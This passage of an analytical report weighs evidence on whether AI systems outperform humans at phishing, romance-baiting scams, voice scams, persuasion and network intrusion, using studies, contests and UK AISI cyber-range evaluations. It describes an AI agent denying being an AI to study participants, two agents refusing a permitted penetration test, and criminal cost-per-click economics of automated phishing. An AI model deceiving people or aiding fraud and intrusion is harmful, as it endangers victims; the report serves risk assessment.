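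Earlier results don't show a simple upward trend for AI either. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) compared emails by GPT-4 with emails that people had designed using a set of persuasion rules called the V-Triad. According to Czybik and colleagues, click rates among the 112 participants reached 44% for the AI emails and 79% for the human-designed ones. A year later, Heiding and colleagues reported 54% for both. The AI figure had risen by 10 points and the human figure had fallen by 25, so most of the gap closed because the human emails did worse. The participants and emails had also changed, so the difference between the two experiments is weak evidence about progress in AI.

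Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has also reported that its AI system beat its red team, the staff who imitate attackers. Hoxhunt ran both sides of the contest, and reports that AI phishing is improving help it sell training. The claim may be right, but it needs independent confirmation before it can settle the disagreement between the two academic studies.

Neither academic study tested the leading models of 2026, which would probably write better emails than the models of 2024. It is unknown whether they would now beat an expert who writes to each person individually.

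### When cheap emails beat better ones

A criminal could reasonably prefer the AI in the German experiment even though its emails were worse. The relevant measure for someone with a fixed budget is:

clicks per dollar = click rate ÷ cost per email

At click rates of 10.0% and 24.2%, automation gives more clicks per dollar when

0.100 ÷ (cost of an AI email) > 0.242 ÷ (cost of a human email)

An AI email costs less per click than a human one if its price is below about 41% of the human email's, which is the ratio of their click rates (0.100 ÷ 0.242). Czybik and colleagues put the cost of an automated email at about 3 cents, while seven minutes of human work at an assumed $30 an hour costs $3.50. A click then costs 30 cents with AI and about $14.50 with human labour, so AI is some 48 times cheaper. Human labour would cost less per click only at a wage below about 62 cents an hour.

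The result changes when the number of targets is limited. An attacker targeting one company may have only 100 people to email, and can expect 24 clicks from emails written by hand but 10 from those written by AI. Writing by hand costs $3.47 more per target and raises the chance of a click by 14.2 percentage points, so it pays if a click is worth more than about $24. Access to a company's payment system could be worth thousands. A criminal with millions of addresses and few staff would still choose automation, because a person can write only about 68 such emails in an eight-hour day. The system in the experiment produced one every 45 seconds on a single graphics processor, or 640 in eight hours.

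Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, but nobody has measured such profits. The estimate depends on what happens after the click, which neither experiment observed.

Scam emails are cheap to generate with AI, but weeks of conversation with a victim may not be, because they take far more text. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers in scam compounds still cost less than access to commercial models.

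### A week of conversation with a person and an AI

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could do the trust-building in a romance-baiting scam. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks, 10 of whom dropped out for reasons the researchers considered unrelated to the study. The remaining 22, from 12 countries, each texted two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The participants believed that the study was about how people form relationships online and that both partners were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025.

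The human operators were university staff with six hours of training in tactics from real scam manuals. They and the AI followed similar plans for the week and kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each conversation partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The study measured compliance with this request, which stood in for the moment when a scammer sends a victim to a fake investment site.

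About 46% installed the app the AI suggested, and 18% installed the one the human suggested. Participants also reported more trust in the AI on an average of three questionnaires (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a difference this large would arise by chance about seven times in a thousand. The AI's lead was clearest for emotional trust and a sense of connection, and weaker for reliability, where the difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.076).

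The compliance result rests on only about ten people who obeyed the AI and four who obeyed the human. The same participants answered both requests, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many obeyed only one partner. If all four who obeyed the human also obeyed the AI, then six people obeyed only the AI and nobody obeyed only the human, which gives p = 0.03 in an exact test. If none of the four obeyed the AI, the split is ten against four and p = 0.18, which is weak evidence. The AI also recommended a productivity app while the human recommended a puzzle game, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

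The AI may have succeeded partly because it was always available. Participants sent it 70–80% of their messages, and several praised it as an attentive listener. A system that can always reply attentively has an advantage over a staff member who is chatting as part of a job. That advantage would also help in a scam, but it doesn't mean that each of the AI's messages was more persuasive.

Some participants suspected during the week that one of their two partners was an AI, though its denials reassured almost all of them. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, which is plausible, but some participants may have had doubts they never voiced.

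It is hard to say how the AI would compare with real scammers. Gressel and colleagues note that their operators, who were university staff, lacked months of practice and the pressure of forced labour, so experienced scammers would probably narrow the gap. New workers in a scam compound might do no better than these operators. The experiment also left out the stage at which most targets stop replying, because participants had agreed to talk every day. Finally, participants were asked only to install a free app, and people who do that for a friendly stranger may still refuse to send their savings.

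### Synthetic voices in scam calls

The evidence on telephone scams is thinner. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) played 22 people 16 recordings of the opening lines of scam calls. Two synthetic voices and two human speakers read the same scripts about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize, once calmly and once urgently. Listeners correctly identified whether a voice was human or AI 37.5% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

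Bhatti and colleagues conclude that the listeners could not tell the voices apart. But accuracy so far below 50% might mean that people heard a difference and misinterpreted it. Most listeners labelled 75% of the AI clips as human and 62.5% of the human clips as AI. The human speakers, recruited from an online research platform, read out written hesitations and may have sounded less natural than people in a real conversation. There were only four voices, so the result could also depend heavily on the particular speakers.

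Whichever explanation is right, the experiment measured whether people could recognise a synthetic voice, not whether they would obey it. Someone may realise a caller is a machine and still believe it belongs to their bank, since real banks use automated calls. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues in which people complied with scam calls even though they were suspicious.

A live test has to let the caller respond to what the victim says. Figueiredo and colleagues built ViKing, a system that does this by combining a language model with synthetic speech and a telephone connection. Bhatti and colleagues report that ViKing obtained sensitive information at substantial rates in controlled experiments. That is evidence that an AI caller can work, but to show that it works better than a criminal, researchers would need human callers to make the same requests to similar people.

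### Real donations after a conversation with AI

One experiment did involve money, although the request was honest. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of skilled human persuader. The researchers, mainly from the University of Oxford and UK AISI, registered their plans for the main experiments in advance.

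For the donation test, the researchers hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had collected money for the charity Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and could win prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026. Participants chatted by text with a canvasser or the AI, typically for about ten minutes, without being told which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. All 2,888 participants then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

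Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence has a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1, so the AI's lead is well established for this task. The claim that it was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

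A donation is stronger evidence of persuasive skill than a click, and the sample is far larger than in the romance-baiting experiment. The donation experiment still differs from fraud in that the charity was genuine, nobody had to invent an identity, and participants gave away part of a small bonus they had just received. The canvassers also had to type, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that people may be more persuasive by voice or face to face.

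The effect on donations did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what people gave. The fading effect would matter little in a scam where the victim pays during the conversation, but it might matter more if the victim had time to reconsider before making a large transfer.

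The group's other experiments help explain the AI's advantage. AI systems beat 56 elite debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale at changing people's views on political issues. The AI replied in less than a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write at roughly human length and speed, and its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The estimated difference was zero, with an interval of about 1.7 points either way.

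A scammer who poses as a person may not be able to use that speed, because a long answer within a second would look suspicious. A fake customer-service chat could use it more freely. Human scammers are also faster than the people in these experiments, who could not paste prepared scripts as workers in scam compounds do. But false claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants were largely unable to tell them apart, so an AI would probably lose little persuasiveness by lying.

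In the romance-baiting experiment, Gressel and colleagues had their agent write short messages and wait before answering. It still gained more trust than the human operators, so speed and message length cannot explain the result. Constant attention may matter more than the amount of information when the aim is friendship. But the operators had only six hours of training, and more skilled ones might have gained just as much trust as the agent.

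## Contests between AI agents and human hackers on the same targets

In the romance-baiting and donation experiments, people and AI systems did the same job on similar targets. The equivalent in hacking is to have both attack the same computer system under the same rules. This gives stronger evidence than comparing an AI system with an expert's estimate of how long a person would need, because the estimate may be wrong. An unusually easy or hard target computer also affects both sides.

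Contests on live systems are rare because the owner has to permit the attack, somebody has to protect the people who depend on the system, and skilled testers are expensive. These contests are also hard to repeat with newer AI, because a responsible owner fixes the flaws that contestants report.

### ARTEMIS on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, tested AI agents and human professionals on a university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 subnets (sections of a network). The ten professionals did penetration testing, which means breaking into systems with the owner's permission and reporting the flaws found. Each was paid a flat fee of $2,000 and had four days of access, with up to ten hours of active work. The professionals and the AI agents used the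 same kind of virtual machine and had a student's login.

The university's rules gave contestants legal protection and banned destructive actions. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the IT department monitored the network.

The researchers entered six existing agents and their own system, ARTEMIS. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model keeps a task list and assigns the tasks to sub-agents, up to eight of which worked at once during the contest. A separate module tries to reproduce each suspected flaw before it is reported. One version of ARTEMIS used OpenAI's GPT-5 throughout. The other, the mixed version, rotated the supervisor's role among five models and used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for the sub-agents. Both versions ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

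The mixed version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten people. It submitted 11 findings, and 9 (82%) were valid. The GPT-5 version came seventh, with 6 valid findings out of 11. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, beat two people, and a research agent called CyAgent took the bottom two places with two different models. The other three agents found nothing. One stalled while mapping the network, and two refused the task, so the scores of those two don't measure their capability.

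GPT-5 finished seventh when it ran in ARTEMIS, eleventh in Codex and last in CyAgent. A contest limited to the existing agents would have made AI look far behind professionals, even though much of that gap came from the software around the model.

The exact rankings are less certain than the general result. Lin and colleagues had too few contestants for a useful statistical test, and the human winner had studied the network before the official start. The researchers also designed the second version of ARTEMIS after analysing how one of the strongest human contestants had attacked the same network. If that version placed second, ARTEMIS had help that no human contestant had.

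### What each side missed

Eight of the ten people found a flaw that gave them control of Windows machines through a remote console on a web page. ARTEMIS missed the flaw because it worked through text commands and had trouble using a page designed for a mouse. It reported only minor misconfigurations in the same product.

Using text commands helped ARTEMIS in another case. Six people found a flaw in a server-management device with a modern web page, but none found the same flaw in an older device because their browsers would not load its page. Both versions of ARTEMIS got into the older device.

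ARTEMIS also made more false reports. Eight of the ten people submitted only valid findings. ARTEMIS reported logging in with default passwords when the system had sent it back to the login page, a mistake a person looking at the screen would easily notice.

Lin and colleagues later gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It found each flaw with at least one level of hint. The researchers concluded that its main difficulty was noticing promising patterns, not exploiting them. That seems right for these four flaws, but noticing such patterns is much of the work on a network of 8,000 machines.

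### What the AI cost

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as a professional at $60. The paper's abstract compares the professional's rate with the $18 an hour that some versions cost, but the $18 version came seventh.

The cost per valid finding is more favourable to AI. Over ten hours, it was about $30 for the GPT-5 version and $66 for the mixed version. The ten people averaged 6.9 valid findings each, or about $87 per finding at $60 an hour. The AI figures cover only the use of the models, not the researcher who watched every session, though a criminal might do without one.

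### How the scoring rule changes the ranking

Lin and colleagues scored each valid finding by adding three numbers:

score = difficulty of finding the flaw + difficulty of exploiting it + severity weight

Each difficulty runs from 1 to 10. The severity weight is 8 for a critical flaw, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informative. If a contestant confirmed a flaw existed but did not exploit it, the formula subtracts a fifth of the exploitation difficulty instead of adding all of it.

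Suppose one contestant takes over a server through a default password. This is a critical flaw with both difficulties rated 3, so it earns 3 + 3 + 8 = 14 points. Another contestant exploits two low-severity flaws, each with both difficulties rated 4, and earns 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 points for each. The second contestant wins by 20 points to 14, although a criminal would rather have the server. If only severity counted, the first contestant would win by 8 points to 4.

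The choice of rule also affects the real results. The table shows the top four contestants' scores, recalculated from the paper's results and list of findings. P1, P2 and P4 are people.

| Scoring rule | P1 | ARTEMIS, mixed version | P2 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 111.4 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 85.8 |
| Severity only | 44 | 54 | 45 | 64 |
| Difficulty only | 67.4 | 41.2 | 45.0 | 21.8 |
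| Number of valid findings | 13 | 9 | 8 | 13 |
| Full credit for unexploited flaws | 139 | 112 | 90 | 153 |

ARTEMIS stays in the top three under every scoring rule, so the claim that it competed with the strongest testers is well supported. The human testers' rankings are much less stable. P4, who reported 13 valid flaws but exploited only a few, moves from fourth place to first if unexploited flaws earn full credit.

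In a comparison with criminals, giving less credit for an unexploited flaw makes sense, because intruders need one they can exploit. Rewarding difficulty makes less sense, because a criminal gains nothing from choosing a harder way in. Lin and colleagues rewarded it as a deliberate departure from ordinary testing practice, which favours easy flaws.

The formula also has no penalty for false reports. With a three-point deduction for each invalid submission, ARTEMIS would have dropped to 89.2 points and third place, just behind P2. Its lead over P4 may also be smaller than published, since the severity weights in the list of findings add up to 72 for P4, not 64. With 72, P4 would have finished 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS.

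### Competitions with hundreds of human teams

Hacking competitions have far more human contestants, but most use prepared puzzles instead of a working network. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe AI vs. Humans, a contest they organised with Hack The Box in March 2025. It had 403 registered teams, 20 puzzles and a 48-hour limit. Seven AI agents finished between 20th and 66th, and four of them solved 19 puzzles.

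Petrov and Volkov place the best agent in the top 5% of teams, but their ranking counts 245 registered teams that solved nothing, many of which may never have tried. Among teams that solved at least one puzzle, the agent was in the top 13%.

The puzzles also suited the AI. The organisers wanted to make entry easy, so they chose ones that an agent could solve without contacting another machine. Later that month the best agent, CAI, entered Cyber Apocalypse, a competition with 8,129 registered teams, where about two thirds of the puzzles required such contact. CAI solved 20 of 62 and came 859th. It is also uncertain how autonomous CAI was. Petrov and Volkov call the agents in AI vs. Humans fully autonomous, but *CAI* (2025), a paper by the agent's developers, describes their entry as "mostly autonomous" with minimal human supervision.

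An AI system has since won a small contest, a four-hour event at Florida State University in November 2025. *STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that its system scored 215 points against 205 for the best human team. Twenty-two teams solved at least one puzzle. The paper sensibly presents this narrow win as proof that an AI system can win a live contest, not that AI is generally better than human experts. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that people supervised the AI entrants in the larger NeuroGrid contest that month, which makes it less useful here.

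CAI's developers argued in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that puzzle contests had become "a solved game" for well-built agents. The newest comparable contest, CODEGATE 2026 in Seoul, counts against this. Its organisers and KAIST, a South Korean research university, built an "AI hacker" to face the same problems as the human teams in a 24-hour final in July (정, 2026, *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*, published before the event). The AI came 18th (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*).

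The other finalists were 20 strong teams from an online qualifying round with 3,333 participants (박, *88개국 3333명 참가 '코드게이트 2026' 성료…韓 2·3위 차지*, 2026), and the AI beat only two or three of them. *Mind against machine* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes the AI as a special guest, so it had not had to qualify. 유 also reports that combining several AI models was decisive for winning, which suggests that the human teams used AI too. The AI hacker may have lost to people using AI, and a different agent might have done better.

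Contests between AI and unaided people are becoming harder to hold. At the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had AI agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). DEF CON, one of the most prestigious hacking competitions, did not restrict AI in its August final, according to 이's *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록*.

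### Bug bounties on live systems

In bug bounty programmes, organisations reward outsiders for reporting flaws in real systems. The platform HackerOne ranks the hackers who take part. Metz reported in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai won HackerOne's three-month contest in summer 2026 with models that anyone can download. Criminals can download the same models and avoid the account controls of commercial services. But Tenzai has human staff, so its win is not a clean measure of what the models can do on their own.

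FireCompass, another security company, gives more detail in a press release, *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026). Its system submitted 150 reports from April to June, and the programmes accepted 19. Another 58 earned no credit because someone else had already reported the flaws, but those flaws were real and a criminal could exploit them until the owner repaired them. The budget works out at about $790 per accepted report, or $195 per real flaw if the duplicates are included. These figures come from the company, which has a product to sell. Its "top three" claim also combines several leaderboards, including one for newcomers.

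### From paid testers to criminals

The ten professionals in the ARTEMIS study were probably better at breaking in than most offenders. All had professional certificates, and seven had found flaws, since recorded, in software with thousands or even millions of users. This made them a demanding baseline. But their pay favoured the AI, because they received a flat fee however hard they worked, whereas a thief keeps the proceeds.

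The lack of active defence probably favoured the AI too. The IT department knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS could therefore investigate several machines at once and make false reports without being blocked. But the human hackers also ran noisy scans, and nobody measured which side a normal defence would have caught first.

Contestants didn't have to make money from their access either, which favoured the AI. After finding a flaw, the best human contestants were more likely to use it to go deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. A ransomware group needs someone who can go deeper, but ARTEMIS's approach may be good enough for a broker who sells access to other criminals.

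The fixed target favoured the human contestants. Contestants had to stay on one network and could not deceive its users, whereas criminals can look for an easier target. Software can make many attempts for less money than a person can, so a contest on one network leaves out much of its advantage.

The ten-hour limit was much shorter than most professional tests, which last one to two weeks, and it is unclear which side this favoured. ARTEMIS was the only contestant still submitting flaws after eight and a half hours (Jones, 2025, *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*). That suggests it would benefit from more time, but so might people who can build on the access they have gained.

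## Hacking tests scored against estimated human time

Contests like the one ARTEMIS entered need skilled people every time a new AI system appears. A cheaper method is to find out how long each hacking task takes a skilled person once, then give the same tasks to one model after another. The result is the model's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Security researchers have since used it for hacking.

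### From task times to a horizon

Researchers collect tasks of very different lengths and assign each a human time by timing experts or asking them for an estimate. The model then attempts every task, ideally several times because its success can vary between runs. The researchers fit a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% or 80% chance of success.

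The curve is a logistic function, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1. One way to write it is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is 50%), and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model attempts three tasks ten times each, and solves a 15-minute task eight times, a one-hour task five times and a four-hour task twice. A curve with h = 1 hour and b = 1 passes through all three results, so the model's 50% horizon is one hour and its 80% horizon is 15 minutes. A second model with the same 50% horizon but a steeper curve (b = 2) would have an 80% horizon of 30 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data on 228 software tasks, describes the whole curve as a more complete summary than the 50% horizon.

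In METR's data, the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is about as large as the first model's. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calculates that the best models' success rate on tasks of the same length takes about 14 months to rise from 50% to 80%. METR's horizon was doubling every seven months at the time, so 14 months is two doublings, which makes the 50% horizon about four times the 80% horizon.

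The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a one-hour horizon may finish such a task in five minutes or take all night. Errors in the human times affect the horizon's level more than its trend. If experts need twice as long as the researchers assumed on every task, every horizon doubles, but the doubling time (the period in which the best models' horizon doubles) stays the same. The trend is wrong only if the errors differ between short and long tasks. That could easily happen, because long tasks are expensive to time, so researchers often have to rely on estimates.

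### Whose time counts

The horizon depends heavily on whose time the researchers use. Petrov and Volkov analysed the Cyber Apocalypse competition of March 2025 and found that AI agents could solve puzzles that took a median participant about an hour. A few months later, Peters measured a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, according to *extending cyber task horizons* (2025). The figure was lower because the two studies used different tasks and different people's times, not because the models had become worse. Petrov and Volkov also had outside teams building agents to win, whereas Peters gave each model one attempt per task.

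Peters relied heavily on AI to help estimate the human times. In the discussion of his original post, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025), he agreed with a reader that the competition times he had used as his main reference were not comparable with other completion times. He also agreed that this could help explain his low horizon estimates. Competition times often come from the first team to solve a puzzle, and that team is likely to be much faster than an ordinary professional.

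Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, published a larger study in 2026 meant to correct these weaknesses. Ten offensive security professionals helped calibrate the time estimates for its 291 tasks, which came from seven existing test sets and included real flaws in published software as well as CTFs. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) lists the test sets. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Cybersecurity Tasks* (Miller, 2026), a conference talk by one of the collaborators, describes a companion study in which people also attempted tasks of increasing length. Ten professionals are still very few for 291 tasks, so many of the times probably depend on one person's speed or judgement.

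Lyptus found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. The two best models it tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of 3.2 hours, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, with 3.1 hours. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives the starting point as 30 seconds, for GPT-2 in 2019. Going from 30 seconds to three hours in seven years takes about 8.5 doublings, or one every ten months, which is consistent with the long-term figure. The faster rate since 2024 is less certain because it is based on a shorter period and fewer models.

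### The UK institute's revised estimates

UK AISI measures horizons with what it calls a narrow suite, where each task tests a limited skill such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It mainly reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

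UK AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months by February 2026. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did far better than either trend predicted. UK AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new, faster trend. The table compares these estimates with others, and its last column is calculated from the doubling time.

| Source | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
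|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | Since 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus | Since 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| UK AISI, November 2025 | Not stated | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| UK AISI, February 2026 | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR (software tasks) | Since late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

All the estimates show fast progress, but the differences between them grow quickly when the trend is extended. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months multiplies the horizon by 8, while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. UK AISI checked whether its February figure depended on any single model, and leaving one out moved the doubling time only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check does not cover errors in the estimated human times.

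The suite is also too easy for the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Without failures on long tasks, researchers can tell that the model's time horizon is long, but they can't estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%.

### What a larger budget changes

UK AISI limits each attempt in its suite to 2.5 million tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The limit makes models from different years comparable but lowers their scores. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

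Lyptus measured the effect of such a limit on GPT-5.3 Codex. The model's horizon was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens. It rose to 10.5 hours with ten million, The Decoder reports. At Lyptus's doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress.

A time horizon therefore depends on the model's budget and tools as well as the model itself, and weak elicitation can make a capable model score poorly. UK AISI found that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so a low limit understates their ability more than that of older models and makes progress look slower than it is.

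Token limits lower agents' scores most on long tasks, and a further UK AISI study explains why. The study, reported in The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*, compared human times with token use on 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. An agent needed thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's. About 8% of the hacking tasks were solved only with budgets above ten million tokens. An agent that fails a long task may therefore have run out of tokens.

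On these round figures, a task that would take a person 60 times as long takes the AI about 1,000 times as many tokens. If token prices stay the same, the AI's cost advantage over a person therefore shrinks as tasks get longer.

### Attacks on small simulated companies

Even a 12-hour puzzle may test only one skill, so UK AISI also tests multi-step attacks on cyber ranges. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and UK AISI estimates that it would take an expert about 20 hours. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In both, the attacker starts with access to the network.

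In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). It solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, so doing well on separate puzzles did not guarantee success in a long attack. GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts in the first report and 3 of 10 in a later one. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10.

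Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score this closely. If a model's true success rate on The Last Ones were 45%, it could easily score 3 in one set of ten attempts and 6 in the next. The change from no completions by any model to several is stronger evidence of progress.

The token budget affected results here too. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, and UK AISI, which allowed up to 100 million, expected a larger budget to improve performance. The two ranges also favoured the attacker because they had no active defenders or defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alerts.

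### Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences

On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from a harder range in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, helped review its design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no route that the designers planted for the attacker to find.

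Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the company defends its network by dividing it into three separately administered parts, for office, management and research systems. Administrators must use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and protective software runs on the machines. The models started without any login details, and their goal was administrative control of the research systems.

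| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which would be unlikely if its true success rate were below about 78%. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

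GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, at a cost of about $2.30 per million. At that price, the ten million tokens that raised GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon to 10.5 hours would cost $23, which almost any criminal could afford. A week-long task might require at least a billion tokens, which would cost $2,300, close to the $2,400 that a professional would earn in 40 hours at the ARTEMIS study's rate of $60 an hour. But newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work, so this rough calculation could soon be out of date.

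### What made Zero Energy easier than a real attack

UK AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what the models can do autonomously, not what the public versions would agree to do. The network had automatic protective software but no security team to investigate alerts or disconnect a machine. The lack of a security team is probably the most important difference from an attack on a well-run company, because a 15-hour intrusion gives defenders time to notice it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

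A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the edge of the network. They still had no login details, but they skipped a stage that the designers had meant to test. This weakens the claim that the models can break in from outside. It matters less for a ransomware group, which can buy access from a broker and needs help with the later stages of the attack.

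Other conditions also made the attack easier. A built-in Windows protection for login details was turned off because it did not work properly on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The goal was also narrow, since the models did not have to find and remove valuable files, lock the systems or collect a ransom.

The network's small size and lack of real users could have made it easier or harder to attack than a real one. Most organisations use cloud services, which Zero Energy did not include and which a model might find harder to attack. But real networks also have forgotten machines and careless employees, which could make them easier to attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports Haigh's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into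 some British companies' networks by themselves. That seems a reasonable conclusion from the test if it refers to the weaker networks.

There is no human baseline for Zero Energy. None of the press coverage mentions a person attempting the range or estimates how long an expert would need. The closest thing to a human attempt is the NCSC's review of the design. Diario TI's news report *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* states that the review found no complete route to the target, but it relies on another site for this detail. Reviewing a design is very different from spending days attacking the network with tools. The models may well have found something the reviewers missed, but this does not show they would beat a team of professional intruders with the same access.

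### Real products without planted flaws

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an evaluation that Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked on with OpenAI. In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, a model must achieve a specific security goal against real, current software or hardware that has no planted flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

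| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose slightly from easy to hard. The predictions were therefore a poor guide to which challenges these models would fail. Time horizons have a similar problem, because they rest on the assumption that AI success generally falls as tasks take people longer. UK AISI accepts that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, and that it easily completes others that people find hard.

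The failure on every elite challenge suggests that some targets were still out of reach. Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. UK AISI also calls Zero Energy hardened, but its result doesn't contradict Irregular's, because Zero Energy had some protections switched off. An attacker on a network can also combine small weaknesses in several machines, which may not be possible against a single well-protected product.

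A smaller set of Irregular's challenges tested evasion, the ability to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model was hardly better at evasion, although it was much better at breaking in. Someone using only tests without defenders, such as Zero Energy, would see the improvement in breaking in but not the lack of improvement in evasion.

### Comparing expert hours with a criminal's work

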